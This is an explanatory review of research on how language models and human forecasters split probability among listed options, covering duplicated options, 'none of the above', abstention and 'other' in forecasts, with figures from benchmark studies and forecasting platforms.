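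In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev by duplicating one option while keeping a different one beside it, which Munot's experiment with copies did not do. In the main datasets, Jev had to identify what a user's message was about, for example which banking problem the customer had. They first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The comparison covers 547 messages on which both original labels had a real chance.

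Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct label's share from 65.6% to 64.0%. If the paraphrase were as strong as the original wording, it would double the wrong answer's weight, and the ratio rule would predict about 49% for the correct label. In Jev's answers, almost all of the paraphrase's share came from the original wording. The paraphrase got 12.4%, about a third of the two wordings' combined 36.0%.

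The wrong answer's total rose from 34.4% to 36.0% when it had two entries instead of one, so Jev shows very slight partition dependence. In the equal-shares formula, the wrong answer goes from 1/2 of the entries to 2/3, which adds a/6 to its total. A rise of 1.6 points therefore corresponds to an a of about 0.1.

The formula fails in longer lists, however. Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to the original two, up to a total of 255 options. With a at 0.1, two unrelated labels in a list of four should get 5% between them, but Jev gave them 0.2%. In lists of 8 to 255 options, each unrelated label got roughly 0.03%, however many there were. A fixed pull towards equal shares would instead give the unrelated labels nearly the same combined share in every long list. Jev apparently gives an extra option a noticeable share only if it is plausible.

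Two smaller models in the same study, Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, were much more partition dependent. Kev-4B is a decision model that scores each option separately. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model, for which Rajput and colleagues used the token probability of each option's name. If the correct and wrong answers start at 50% each, the average changes in log-odds imply that adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer raises that answer's total probability to about 64% for Kev and 61% for Qwen, compared with 53% for Jev and 67% under the ratio rule.

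In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) found a larger effect in Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters. When a customer asked about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee, Laya gave the correct category 91% and "finding nearby ATMs" 3%. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the ATM option, the correct category fell to 17% and the six ATM options together received 82%.

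Over 100 such questions, the duplicated wrong option's average share rose from 5% to 49%, and accuracy fell from 88% to 56%. Neither simple account explains a rise this large. Under the ratio rule, the six versions would get at most about 25% in total, even if every paraphrase were as strong as the original. Under equal shares, they would get at most 14%, because the wrong option's original 5% on a list of four limits *a* to about 0.21. Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute the excess to the way Laya reads its options together, which lets near-duplicates raise one another's scores before the softmax.

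Duplicating the correct option also raises its total share, which averaged 81% with one version on the list and 95% with six.

Paraphrases are an odd way to split an option because they are all true together. Ahmmed and Tuhin therefore also replaced the wrong option with narrower, mutually exclusive categories, which is much closer to dividing "a travel problem" into traffic, trains and the rest. Laya's accuracy fell from 88% to 77%, and that of another small model, Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, fell from 96% to 85%. A coherent judge's accuracy would not fall, because a right answer that is more probable than a wrong category must also be more probable than any part of that category. The drop shows that the models sometimes rated a part above a right answer they had rated above the whole category, though accuracy alone can't show how much the category's total probability rose.

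Ahmmed and Tuhin correct for near-copies by estimating how many an option has and dividing its weight by that number. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD from 57% to 74% on lists with five paraphrases. It did not improve the accuracy of Laya, whose scores are already distorted before the division.

### Entries that nobody would choose

Adding an option can change the odds between the existing options even when the new one gets almost no probability. Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated news topic to Jev's two labels. The topic received at most 0.1%, but the log-odds between the original labels typically moved by 0.20 to 0.23 beyond what random variation would cause, enough to turn 70% into about 66% or 74%. At 255 options the typical shift was about 1, which would turn 70% into as low as 46% or as high as 86%. Long unrelated padding lowered the odds of the correct label on average,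 and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

In Laya the odds moved the other way. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) built lists of 2 to 35 options, with each longer list containing the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the correct option against a fixed rival by between 1.3 and 7.9. The equal-shares formula also predicts that the odds of a stronger option against a weaker one will rise, because the pull of a/n weakens as n grows. This result isn't strong support for the formula, because the formula fits Laya's response to paraphrases badly.

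Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids the problem almost entirely, but Rajput and colleagues found that picking the option with the highest "yes" was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list.

### Numerical ranges and the controls they need

Splitting a range of numbers is a cleaner way to vary a partition, because the finer list doesn't bring overlooked causes to mind. For next year's rainfall, one list might be "under 600 mm; 600 mm or more" and another "under 600 mm; 600 to 700 mm; 700 to 800 mm; 800 mm or more". The last three options in the second list together cover the same event as "600 mm or more" in the first. No published experiment appears to make this comparison on a current model and report the totals. The closest is a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, summarised by Khan and colleagues, which refined rating scales from 2 to 14 steps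 and found that every model used less of the scale as the steps became finer. However, it measured the scores that models give, not the probabilities they assign to a range.

The readout could hide an effect in such a test, because splitting one option may not visibly change the shares if the model puts nearly all its probability on another. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, for which equal shares would be almost exactly right. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its token probability on red. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini nearly always favoured whichever colour came first.

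Experiments that split options also need to control for order, because splitting the first entry into three moves the second entry to fourth place. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the options in 1,700 questions and found that Jev 1.14 changed its answer on 409 of them. Its accuracy barely changed, because 113 answers went from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. Experimenters should therefore present each list in several orders, and also several times in the same order, so that they can subtract the variation that occurs without reordering.

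Longer lists also add new labels, such as C and D when a list grows from two entries to four. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes how models tend to give earlier letters more probability than later ones, regardless of the options' content. Rajput and colleagues checked for a related problem by giving their options names such as "Option 37" and moving the real names into the descriptions. The effect of adding an option was just as large.

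Splitting an event also adds text, and the extra words alone might raise its probability. One could separate the two effects by comparing a single entry, "heavy traffic, a missed train or another travel problem", with the same words spread over three entries. Any further rise would come from the number of entries. A second useful comparison keeps the list at four entries but splits the rival instead. With a at 0.25 and a belief of 20%, the predicted probability of a travel problem is 33.75% when it has three of the four entries and 21.25% when "something else" has three. This difference is twice as large as the one predicted between the original two-entry and four-entry lists.

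The suggestion that listed options are worth considering is the hardest thing to remove. If a repair form names three faults in a pump's seal and puts everything else under "other", its author probably had reasons, and a sensible reader would consider seal faults more likely. An experimenter can avoid this by using a coin toss to split an option. If the question is why a friend is late, the options could be "a travel problem, and this coin lands heads", "a travel problem, and this coin lands tails" and "something else". The split carries no information about why the friend is late, so a higher total for the two travel options than for a single one could not be a reasonable response to what the list's author seemed to know.

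## "None of the above" when every listed answer is wrong

Researchers test whether language models use a catch-all sensibly by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question and adding "none of the above". They record how often a model chooses the catch-all, or how much probability the model assigns to it. The experimenter knows from the start that the catch-all is right, unlike in a forecast, where "other" stands for events that have not happened yet.

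Suppose a model gives four answers 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%, on the understanding that one of them is right. Someone then replaces the 80% answer with "none of the above". The catch-all now covers the answer that disappeared, plus any answer that was never on the list. If the model puts a probability u on the right answer never having been listed, the catch-all should get

0.8 × (1 − u) + u = 0.8 + 0.2u

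which is at least 80%. If it gets 20% instead, the model's probability for an answer depends on whether the list spells that answer out.

Most experiments record only the model's choice, which is a cruder measure than its probabilities. A model that assigns 40% to the catch-all and 45% to a wrong answer gets the question wrong, just like a model that assigns the catch-all 0%, even though 40% may be sensible on a hard question. A high score doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model that always chose the catch-all would score 100%. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how often the model chooses the catch-all when the right answer is listed.

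### Exam questions in 2025

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions with four answers each. They created versions of the questions in which "none of the above" replaced either the right answer or a random wrong one. They used GPT-4o to screen out questions where the swap would leave another defensible answer. For example, removing "a fetus" from the options for a question about an unborn vertebrate makes "an embryo" look right. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the table shows their accuracy.

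| | Original question | Catch-all is right | Catch-all is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

These scores date from early 2025, and some newer models do much better. Students also have this trouble. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which the average exam score dropped from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

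"None of the above" affected the models' answers even when it was wrong. In the last column, a model that never chose it would have one fewer wrong answer to choose from, and should do at least as well as on the original question. Instead, average accuracy fell by 6 points. If the two remaining wrong answers attracted as many errors as before, the models chose "none of the above" about 15% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 35% when it was right. This rough estimate suggests that their choices carried some information about whether the correct answer was missing.

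### Two kinds of mistake in newer models

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake directly in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took reading-comprehension questions about long articles, removed the right answer from 40% of them, and included "none of these" as an option on every question. The models answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

| | Picked a wrong answer when the right one was missing | Picked "none of these" when the right one was listed |
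|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 15% |

The best of these models now chooses "none of the above" nine times out of ten when the correct answer is missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash does nearly as well, but partly because it chooses that option more readily in general, and it wrongly rejects more than a quarter of the lists that do contain the answer.

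Eltahir and colleagues also tried leaving "none of these" off the list and saying in the instructions that the model could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed, picking a wrong answer 12% of the time, but Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 46% to 97.5%. The questions and missing answers were the same, and "none" was allowed both times, so giving the catch-all its own entry on the list matters a great deal for some models.

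### Confidence after the right answer disappears

These experiments don't show how much probability the catch-all gets when a model doesn't choose it. The best evidence on that comes from video questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. On the Video-MME question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 69% of questions correctly, but when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, it chose that option only 34% of the time. Most of the smaller open models chose it less than 25% of the time.

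Wang and colleagues compared the token probability that six models gave their chosen answer before and after the right answer was removed. The two distributions largely overlap, so the models were about as confident in a wrong answer as they had been when the right one was available. Most of the catch-all's probabilities were near zero. By the calculation above, a model that gave the right answer 90% should give the catch-all at least 90% once that answer is gone. These models were therefore badly incoherent on questions they could answer, and close calls alone don't explain the failures.

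The study's use of older models limits how far this result extends, as does its requirement that they reply immediately with a letter, which means the token probabilities describe answers given without reasoning. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to check each option against the video first, it chose the catch-all 48% of the time instead of 17%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67% to 64%.

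When the correct answer was missing, the odds that a model would choose "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it on about 23% of the questions it had originally got right and 5% of those it had got wrong, so it still chose a wrong answer on about three-quarters of the first group.

### Wrong answers that are easy or hard to reject

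Munot tested whether plausible wrong answers make models less likely to choose "none of the above", alongside the experiments with copied and removed options. The tests used the decision models Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Some lists held random tools or passages unrelated to the request. Others held the wrong options supplied by the dataset, such as HotpotQA passages on closely related topics. "None of the above" was the only correct choice in every case, and the table shows how often the models chose it.

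| Options on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random HotpotQA passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles in legal cases | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The two HotpotQA rows use the same kind of question and the same phrase, so the drop of 12 to 21 points must come mainly from the passages. Plausibility clearly matters, and the video study has a similar result. Its questions about the order of events had wrong answers closer in meaning to the right one, and Qwen3-VL-8B chose the catch-all 2% of the time on the temporal reasoning questions.

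The legal cases need a different reading. Munot removed nothing from these lists, which come from the 153 of 1,000 test cases in which the European Convention on Human Rights was not violated. A model has to predict that outcome from the facts, and it should start from a probability of about 15%. If it raised that to 30% but still found one article slightly more likely, choosing that article would be reasonable but would count as a failure. Munot reports only the choices for these lists, and added the catch-all only to cases without a violation, so the 7% to 37% figures can't show whether the models gave "none of the above" too little probability or were sensibly unsure.

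Munot also tested the models on lists with no right choice and no catch-all. The models' average confidence, meaning the highest probability on the list, was between 0.49 and 0.87. These figures are compatible with the 100% in the table. Suppose a model gives one passage a 4% chance of being relevant and nine others 0.1% each. If the listed probabilities must add up to 100%, the 4% passage gets 4/4.9, or 82%. With a catch-all on the list, the same estimates would give "none of the above" about 95%.

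Nobody can tell from the 82% alone whether the list contains the right answer. On ordinary datasets, where it does, Jev's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer et al., 2026) reports an average gap of about 3 points between confidence and accuracy in the median dataset. An 82% from Jev therefore usually means the answer is right about four times in five when the list is complete, but any answer chosen from a list without the right one is wrong.

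Luna can also refuse a request. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, compared with about 4% of the lists from the datasets. When Munot added "none of the above" to one refused request, Luna answered it. Luna's average confidence covers only the lists it answered, so the figure may leave out many of the lists in which it found no plausible choice.

### Does doubt explain the rest?

A model that can't solve a problem can't detect that the right answer is missing. So Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used only mathematics questions that each model had solved three times out of three with the right answer on the list. They removed that answer and told the model to write "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. GPT-5 still picked a wrong answer on 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%.

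Their scoring rule gives a further check. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess pays if its probability of being right is above 20%. Kim and Jung varied the penalty between 0.5 and 2 points, which moves the break-even point from 11% to 33%. If doubtful guesses were behind the wrong answers, a harsher penalty should have made them rarer. For GPT-5-mini, the rates were 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% as the penalty rose. (The instruction to abstain when nothing is correct may have overridden the points, so this is evidence against deliberate gambling more than against doubt in general.)

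Some apparent failures come from flawed questions. In a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, the official answer is 1:4, but 15:60 is also listed and remains correct after 1:4 is removed. Kim and Jung dropped 119 of 1,237 questions because they had wrong labels or might have a second correct answer, which raised GPT-5's abstention rate from 82.5% to 88.4%. Studies that skip this step will overstate the problem, probably by more in subjects where answers are less exact.

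In some cases, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning rules out both doubt and a plausible distractor as the cause of its wrong choice. It correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198, wrote that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and chose that. In a problem about graphs, it found the right answer, 3, and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then cited a well-known related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6."

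### An unfamiliar answer, or a habit of picking something

The graph example looks like an inference about the person who wrote the question. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer on the list, so when none fits, a misprint is a more natural explanation than a trick. "None of the above" is also a rare option. Tam and colleagues found it or an equivalent in only 352 MMLU questions (2.5%), so a model trained on similar material would have had few chances to learn that the phrase can be right.

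Models may avoid a catch-all answer because its wording is rare or because it is rarely correct. Tam and colleagues tested several wordings on three models. When the catch-all was correct, the models chose "None of the above" 37% of the time on average, the same as "None of the options are correct", but chose "Answer not found" only 24% of the time. Familiar wording seems to help a little, which suggests that the models don't avoid the phrase "None of the above" in particular.

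Training has a larger effect. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad answers to questions in which the catch-all was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the catch-all was right, this model's accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version trained only on ordinary questions. When the catch-all was wrong, its accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the other version. So part of the gain came from choosing the catch-all more often. The average of the two scores was still about 10 points higher, and accuracy on ordinary questions was the same.

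The habit of picking a listed answer even when all are wrong may come from later training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple sums that they had to answer with "A" or "B", although both options were wrong and there was no catch-all. Qwen2-Math-7B avoided both options 99% of the time before this later training and 16% of the time after it. But DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences, so later training does not always have this effect.

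The comparison also has a problem, because Góral and colleagues counted a response as a success if the model wrote the correct sum, even though the prompt allowed only "A" or "B". A model might therefore do well only because it has not learned to follow instructions. A result from a single finished model is more convincing. When the prompt included a one-sentence warning that the answer might not be among the options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both options 99% of the time, so it could plainly do the sums. Without the warning, it almost never rejected both.

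That gap shows why a low rate of choosing the catch-all is poor evidence that a model has failed to come up with the missing answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have been able to work out the sum in both conditions, which differed in whether the prompt presented a missing answer as a possibility. Current decision models choose the catch-all on nearly every list of random options, so they evidently do not avoid it in general, but they can still choose a plausible option instead.

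### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

"None of the above" means that every other option on the list is wrong. This is true or false regardless of who is answering, so its probability belongs in the same total as the other options. Adding "I don't know" doesn't complete a partition, because it describes the person or model answering and isn't another outcome. For example, someone who gives "true" and "false" 50% each can sensibly choose "I don't know", even though one of the two must be right and "none of the above" has a probability of zero.

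Kim and Jung also tried the instruction "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" on the mathematics questions that a model had reliably solved. Gemini 3.0 Flash then picked a wrong answer 32.5% of the time, compared with 9.1% when they told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. This makes sense because working out an answer that isn't listed gives good reason to conclude that the list is wrong, but little reason to be unsure.

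Models can also make the opposite error, choosing "Unknown" when a listed answer is correct. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. They rarely chose it on ordinary four-option questions, even when they got many wrong. GPT-5.4-nano got about half of one set of reasoning questions wrong but picked "Unknown" for fewer than 6% of them.

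Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect on the logic questions. One model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers much of the abstention, and they note that the models answered 66% of the affected questions correctly without it. But guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50%, and models that could solve about a third of these questions and guessed the rest would score about 66%. A good deal of the abstention may therefore have been reasonable.

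However, when Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they could not answer or because the question had no answer, the response was that the question had no answer at least 94.6% of the time. In logic exercises, "unknown" often means that neither "true" nor "false" follows from the premises, which is much closer to "none of the above" than to "I don't know". Since the word can evidently have either meaning, an experimenter who counts it as a sign of doubt may be counting judgments that none of the listed answers is correct.

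*SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared "none of the above" and "I don't know" as stopping options in a task where a model picks correct options one at a time until it chooses to stop. Once the model has picked every correct option, "none of the above" is true of the rest. Using "I don't know" instead lowered the share of fully correct answers by 1 to 2 points in three small models, which tended to keep picking for longer with that phrase.

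A model might also have doubts that it cannot express with the available options. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev problems with an exact probability, such as drawing a "zor" from 800 zors and 200 nifs. When Jev is asked to choose between "True" and "False" for the statement that the object is a zor, it should give "True" a probability of 80%. Over 365 such items, its choice probabilities were off by 24 points on average, while its answers to yes/no questions about the same statements were off by 8.

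Porcedda proposes that Jev acts as if it had a third share for "uncertain", dropped it, and rescaled the other two. In one example, the three shares are 40.0% true, 36.7% uncertain and 23.3% false. Without the uncertain share, "True" gets 40.0/(40.0 + 23.3), or 63.2%. A program that acts on anything above 50% would then treat the statement as true, although its estimated probability is 40%. Reversing this calculation cut the average error on the choice questions from 24 points to 12.

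As Porcedda acknowledges, a good fit does not prove that Jev has a hidden third value. The formula for the uncertain share has two adjustable numbers, fitted to the same questions, and takes the whole share from the "false" side. It therefore always shifts the result toward "True", as would a simple preference for that word. Porcedda inferred the uncertain share from Jev's ratings on a ten-step truth scale. Offering Jev "I don't know" as a third option would be a more direct test, especially if a second version replaced it with an unrelated word, "Cerulean".

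## "Other" in forecasts with an open list of outcomes

Nobody can list every person who might lead a party in five years or every product a company might release. In forecasts like these, "Other" covers a large and partly unknown set of outcomes, and it may be the most likely entry on the list.

### Five players and everyone else

In *The "Other" Option*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, Steinhardt describes a practice question for the staff of a forecasting class about which NBA basketball player would average the most points per game between 20 and 27 October. Steinhardt gave Giannis Antetokounmpo 19%, Stephen Curry 17%, Luka Dončić 16%, Kevin Durant 13% and LeBron James 12%, which left 23% for "other". Ja Morant came first, and neither he nor the second-place player was among the five Steinhardt had named. Steinhardt later thought "other" should have had 60% to 70%.

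One surprise doesn't make 23% a bad forecast, because events with that probability happen almost one time in four. The better argument is arithmetic. The league has 30 teams, so the list left out the best player on 25 of them. Suppose each of those 25 was half as likely to win as James, which gives each a weight of 6 against his 12. The named players have a total weight of 77, and the share of the other 25 is

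25 × 6 / (25 × 6 + 77) = 150/227 = 66%

Each of the 25 gets less than 3%, yet together they are about twice as likely to win as the five stars.

Steinhardt also estimates the probability of "other" from a new set of weights. Each of the five stars gets a weight of 1, the best player on each of the other 25 teams gets 1/3, and the second-best player on every team gets a quarter of the best player's weight. The total is (5 + 25/3) × 1.25, or 16.7, so the stars have 5/16.7, or 30%, and "other" has 70%. Adding each team's third and fourth players, at 10% and 4% of the best player's weight, raises "other" only to about 73%. Steinhardt made up these weights, and the calculation ignores that players' scores depend on one another.

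Past results provide a check. In the first 18 weeks of the 2020–21 season, Curry led the scoring five times, Bradley Beal four times and Damian Lillard once. None of the other weekly leaders were among the season's top six scorers, so a list of those six would have missed the leader in 8 of the 18 weeks (44%). That is about midway between 23% and 65%, and 18 weeks is a small sample. But this list relies on the final season rankings. Someone writing a list in advance would probably miss the leader more often, which moves the estimate toward Steinhardt's revised figure.

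The winner is hard to predict because weekly scores are noisy. A leading player's weekly total has a standard deviation of about 30 points, and in three weeks of January 2021 the winner beat second place by 12, 2 and 1 points. Steinhardt estimates that 17 to 25 players have averages close enough to the leader's to win in a given week.

For some questions, "other" should get very little probability. Steinhardt found about ten films that might top the box office on one weekend in November 2021. People expected the leading film to earn around $25 million, the next $12 million and the third $5 million. Errors of more than a factor of five seemed hard to imagine, so all the films after the third might together deserve about 1%. No fixed percentage for "other" would suit both questions, because the right figure depends on how many candidates the list leaves out and how close they are to the leading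 ones.

Steinhardt knew that Morant was a good player, so unfamiliarity with the winner does not explain the low figure for "other". Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster quoted in the chapter, attributes the problem to people's reliance on the first examples that come to mind. Yagudin adds that it can arise even in yes/no questions, such as whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, because of the coronavirus. "Yes" and "no" cover every outcome, but asking what else the government might do brought up several plausible alternatives to simply cancelling or going ahead.

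### What forecasting systems do with the remainder

When a language model makes the forecast, its instructions and the software around it affect where the probability of unlisted outcomes goes. Suppose a model's estimate is 40% for Steinhardt's five players combined, including 8% for Curry, and 60% for the rest of the league. The probabilities it reports from that estimate depend on the rules set by its instructions and the software.

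Some systems require a catch-all outcome. FutureSearch sells forecasts made by AI agents, and its probabilities for a list of exclusive outcomes must total exactly 100. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions* instructs users to "add an explicit 'Other' option whenever the list could be incomplete" and warns that without one "every number is inflated." The model can then report its actual probabilities, with 8% for Curry and 60% for "other".

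Other prompts fix the total without requiring a catch-all. Those in *AlphaBet* (2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), two projects on forecasting agents, include the sentence "Multiple-choice probabilities must sum to 1" and ask for one number per listed option. If the list contains only the five players, Curry's 8% becomes 8/40, or 20%, and the probability for the rest of the league falls from 60% to 0. The rule does no harm when the list is complete, as in *AlphaBet*'s example of a football match, where the options are a win for either team or a draw. Whether a forecast can keep the 60% therefore depends on whether the question writer included an option for the other players.

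Both prompts also urge the model to move away from "a reflexive uniform split", which is the ignorance prior. A uniform split is particularly unsuitable for a catch-all. With five named players and "other", it gives "other" 1/6, or 17%, whether "other" covers one more player or several hundred.

Some prompts forbid extra outcomes but don't specify what the probabilities should add up to. The forecasting benchmark prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) includes the line "Do NOT create or invent any additional outcomes." *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) used nearly the same words with four newer models. A model could follow this instruction and still give the five players 40% in total, leaving 60% unassigned. But it could also treat the list as complete because of the instruction and raise the five players' total to 100%.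 The second paper avoided this ambiguity because its questions came from yes/no markets.

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, require only that the total for mutually exclusive outcomes "does not exceed 100%." The model can keep its 8% for Curry, and the missing 60% is left for everyone not named. But a total of 100% also meets this requirement, even if the named outcomes should total only 40%.

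Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires the probabilities on a multiple-choice question to total 100% and offers an "auto-sum" button to adjust them. When it combines several people's forecasts, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians. If the list has no catch-all, scaling a total of 40% up to 100% raises Curry to 20%, as the fixed total does in *AlphaBet*. If the list includes "other", rescaling changes it by the same proportion as the other options.

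Metaculus also has two formats that allow for unexpected outcomes. In a question group, each outcome is a separate yes/no question, and the combined forecasts are "not constrained to sum to 100%", even when only one outcome can occur. In a numerical question with open bounds, forecasters can put probability beyond the ends of the range. One such question, on the highest annualised core inflation in the United States in 2021, had a range that ended at 6.5%, and the true figure was higher. An open bound is an unusually clear catch-all because the range defines exactly which values it covers.

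By contrast, the meaning of "Other" can change during trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in outcomes. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes lists with named outcomes, reserved slots for later additions, and "Other". If the winner is not named on the list at the end, "Other" wins. But each time a reserved slot gets a name, "Other" covers less. Suppose "Other" stands at 10% in an election market, and a previously unnamed candidate with a 6% chance is added. "Other" should fall to 4%, although nobody has changed their mind about the election. Polymarket advises traders to avoid "Other" for this reason. The price of "Other" is also a poor benchmark for a model's estimate unless both use the list from the same day.

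Published forecasts show how easily people confuse a catch-all with a definite outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical Outcomes for Two Stealth Labs* includes a forecast of the field in which the AI company Ineffable Intelligence will have its first headline result by the end of 2028:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Games or simulated environments | 33% |
| No public result by 2028 | 23% |
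| Mathematics or theory | 18% |
| Other domain | 11% |
| Software or computer agents | 10% |
| Robotics or physical world | 5% |

The 23% entry, "no public result", is a specific outcome that anyone could check at the end of 2028. FutureSearch calls it a catch-all, along with a 22% entry for "nothing public" in a similar forecast about Safe Superintelligence, another AI company. In the first forecast, "other domain", at 11%, covers whatever the list fails to name. Without it, rescaling would raise games from 33% to 37%. The Safe Superintelligence list has no such entry. Its other entries are a research publication or demo, a hosted model, a consumer product, and something for businesses or government, and it is unclear where a downloadable model would go.

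### Prophet Arena's score for mutually exclusive outcomes

Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Its 2025 results cover 1,367 events with 72,136 yes/no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. Some of these events have a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. For those, Yang and colleagues checked whether each model's probabilities p₁ to pₘ for the m outcomes added up to one:

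score = 1 if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1, and 0 otherwise

They allowed a small deviation from 1 and averaged the score over all such events. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which sets qualified. The 21 models they tested all scored between 0.993 and 0.996, so their probabilities added up to about 1 on more than 99% of these events.

The prompt did not ask for a total of 1, so the models seem to have applied the rule on their own. The prompt did help by listing the latest market price of each outcome, since such prices usually total close to 100%. But copying the prices doesn't fully explain the models' totals. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the prices for a Madrid win, a draw and an Al Hilal win were about 74%, 15% and 14%, which total 103%. GPT-4o answered 70%, 20% and 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79%, 13% and 8%, both of which total exactly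 100%. The models also gave all their probabilities in one answer, so they could choose the last number to make the total 100%, as GPT-5 could in the election study.

A total of 100% doesn't show whether "other" is the right size. Steinhardt's forecast with 23% on "other" would score 1, and so would the same list with 65% on "other". If Gemini mistakenly classified the list of five stars as complete, a forecast that divided 100% among them would also score 1, while a model that gave them 40% and sensibly left the rest unassigned would score 0. When Gemini classifies lists correctly, the test excludes every list on which an unlisted outcome could win, which are the lists where a missing catch-all matters.

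The score isn't a guide to accuracy in general either. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for mutually exclusive outcomes but the worst Brier score, 0.303. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so answering 50% to every yes/no market would have scored 0.25.

No newer scores of this kind seem to exist. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* has since appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and Bhaskara and colleagues used the benchmark's prompts with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But their study used yes/no markets, so it can't show how newer models handle a long list of outcomes.

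### How often does "other" win?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the probability language models give "other" in real forecasts with how often "other" occurs. Munot came closest by testing what happens when correct answers move into a catch-all, but used exam-style lists instead of real forecasts.

Tournament results are weak evidence at best. Metaculus compares a team of the best forecasting bots with a team of professional human forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The figures for the first quarter of 2025 come from Wilson and Bash, and the later ones from Metaculus.

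| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | −5.0 | +3.5 |

Multiple choice was the bots' weakest format each time. This would be expected if they gave "other" too little probability, but also if they were simply worse at comparing several candidates. The samples are small, with 24 multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025 and only 9 in spring 2026. Metaculus scores a multiple-choice forecast only on the option that occurs, so a bot that gives "other" too little probability loses points when "other" is the outcome and gains a little when a named option is. With nine questions, the result could depend on whether "other" was the outcome once or not at all.

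A direct measurement would start by giving a model the same question with a short list and a long one, in separate conversations. In the basketball example, the short list might name five players and the long list the same five plus five more, each ending with "any other player". If the model is coherent,

"other" on the short list = "other" on the long list + the total for the five added players

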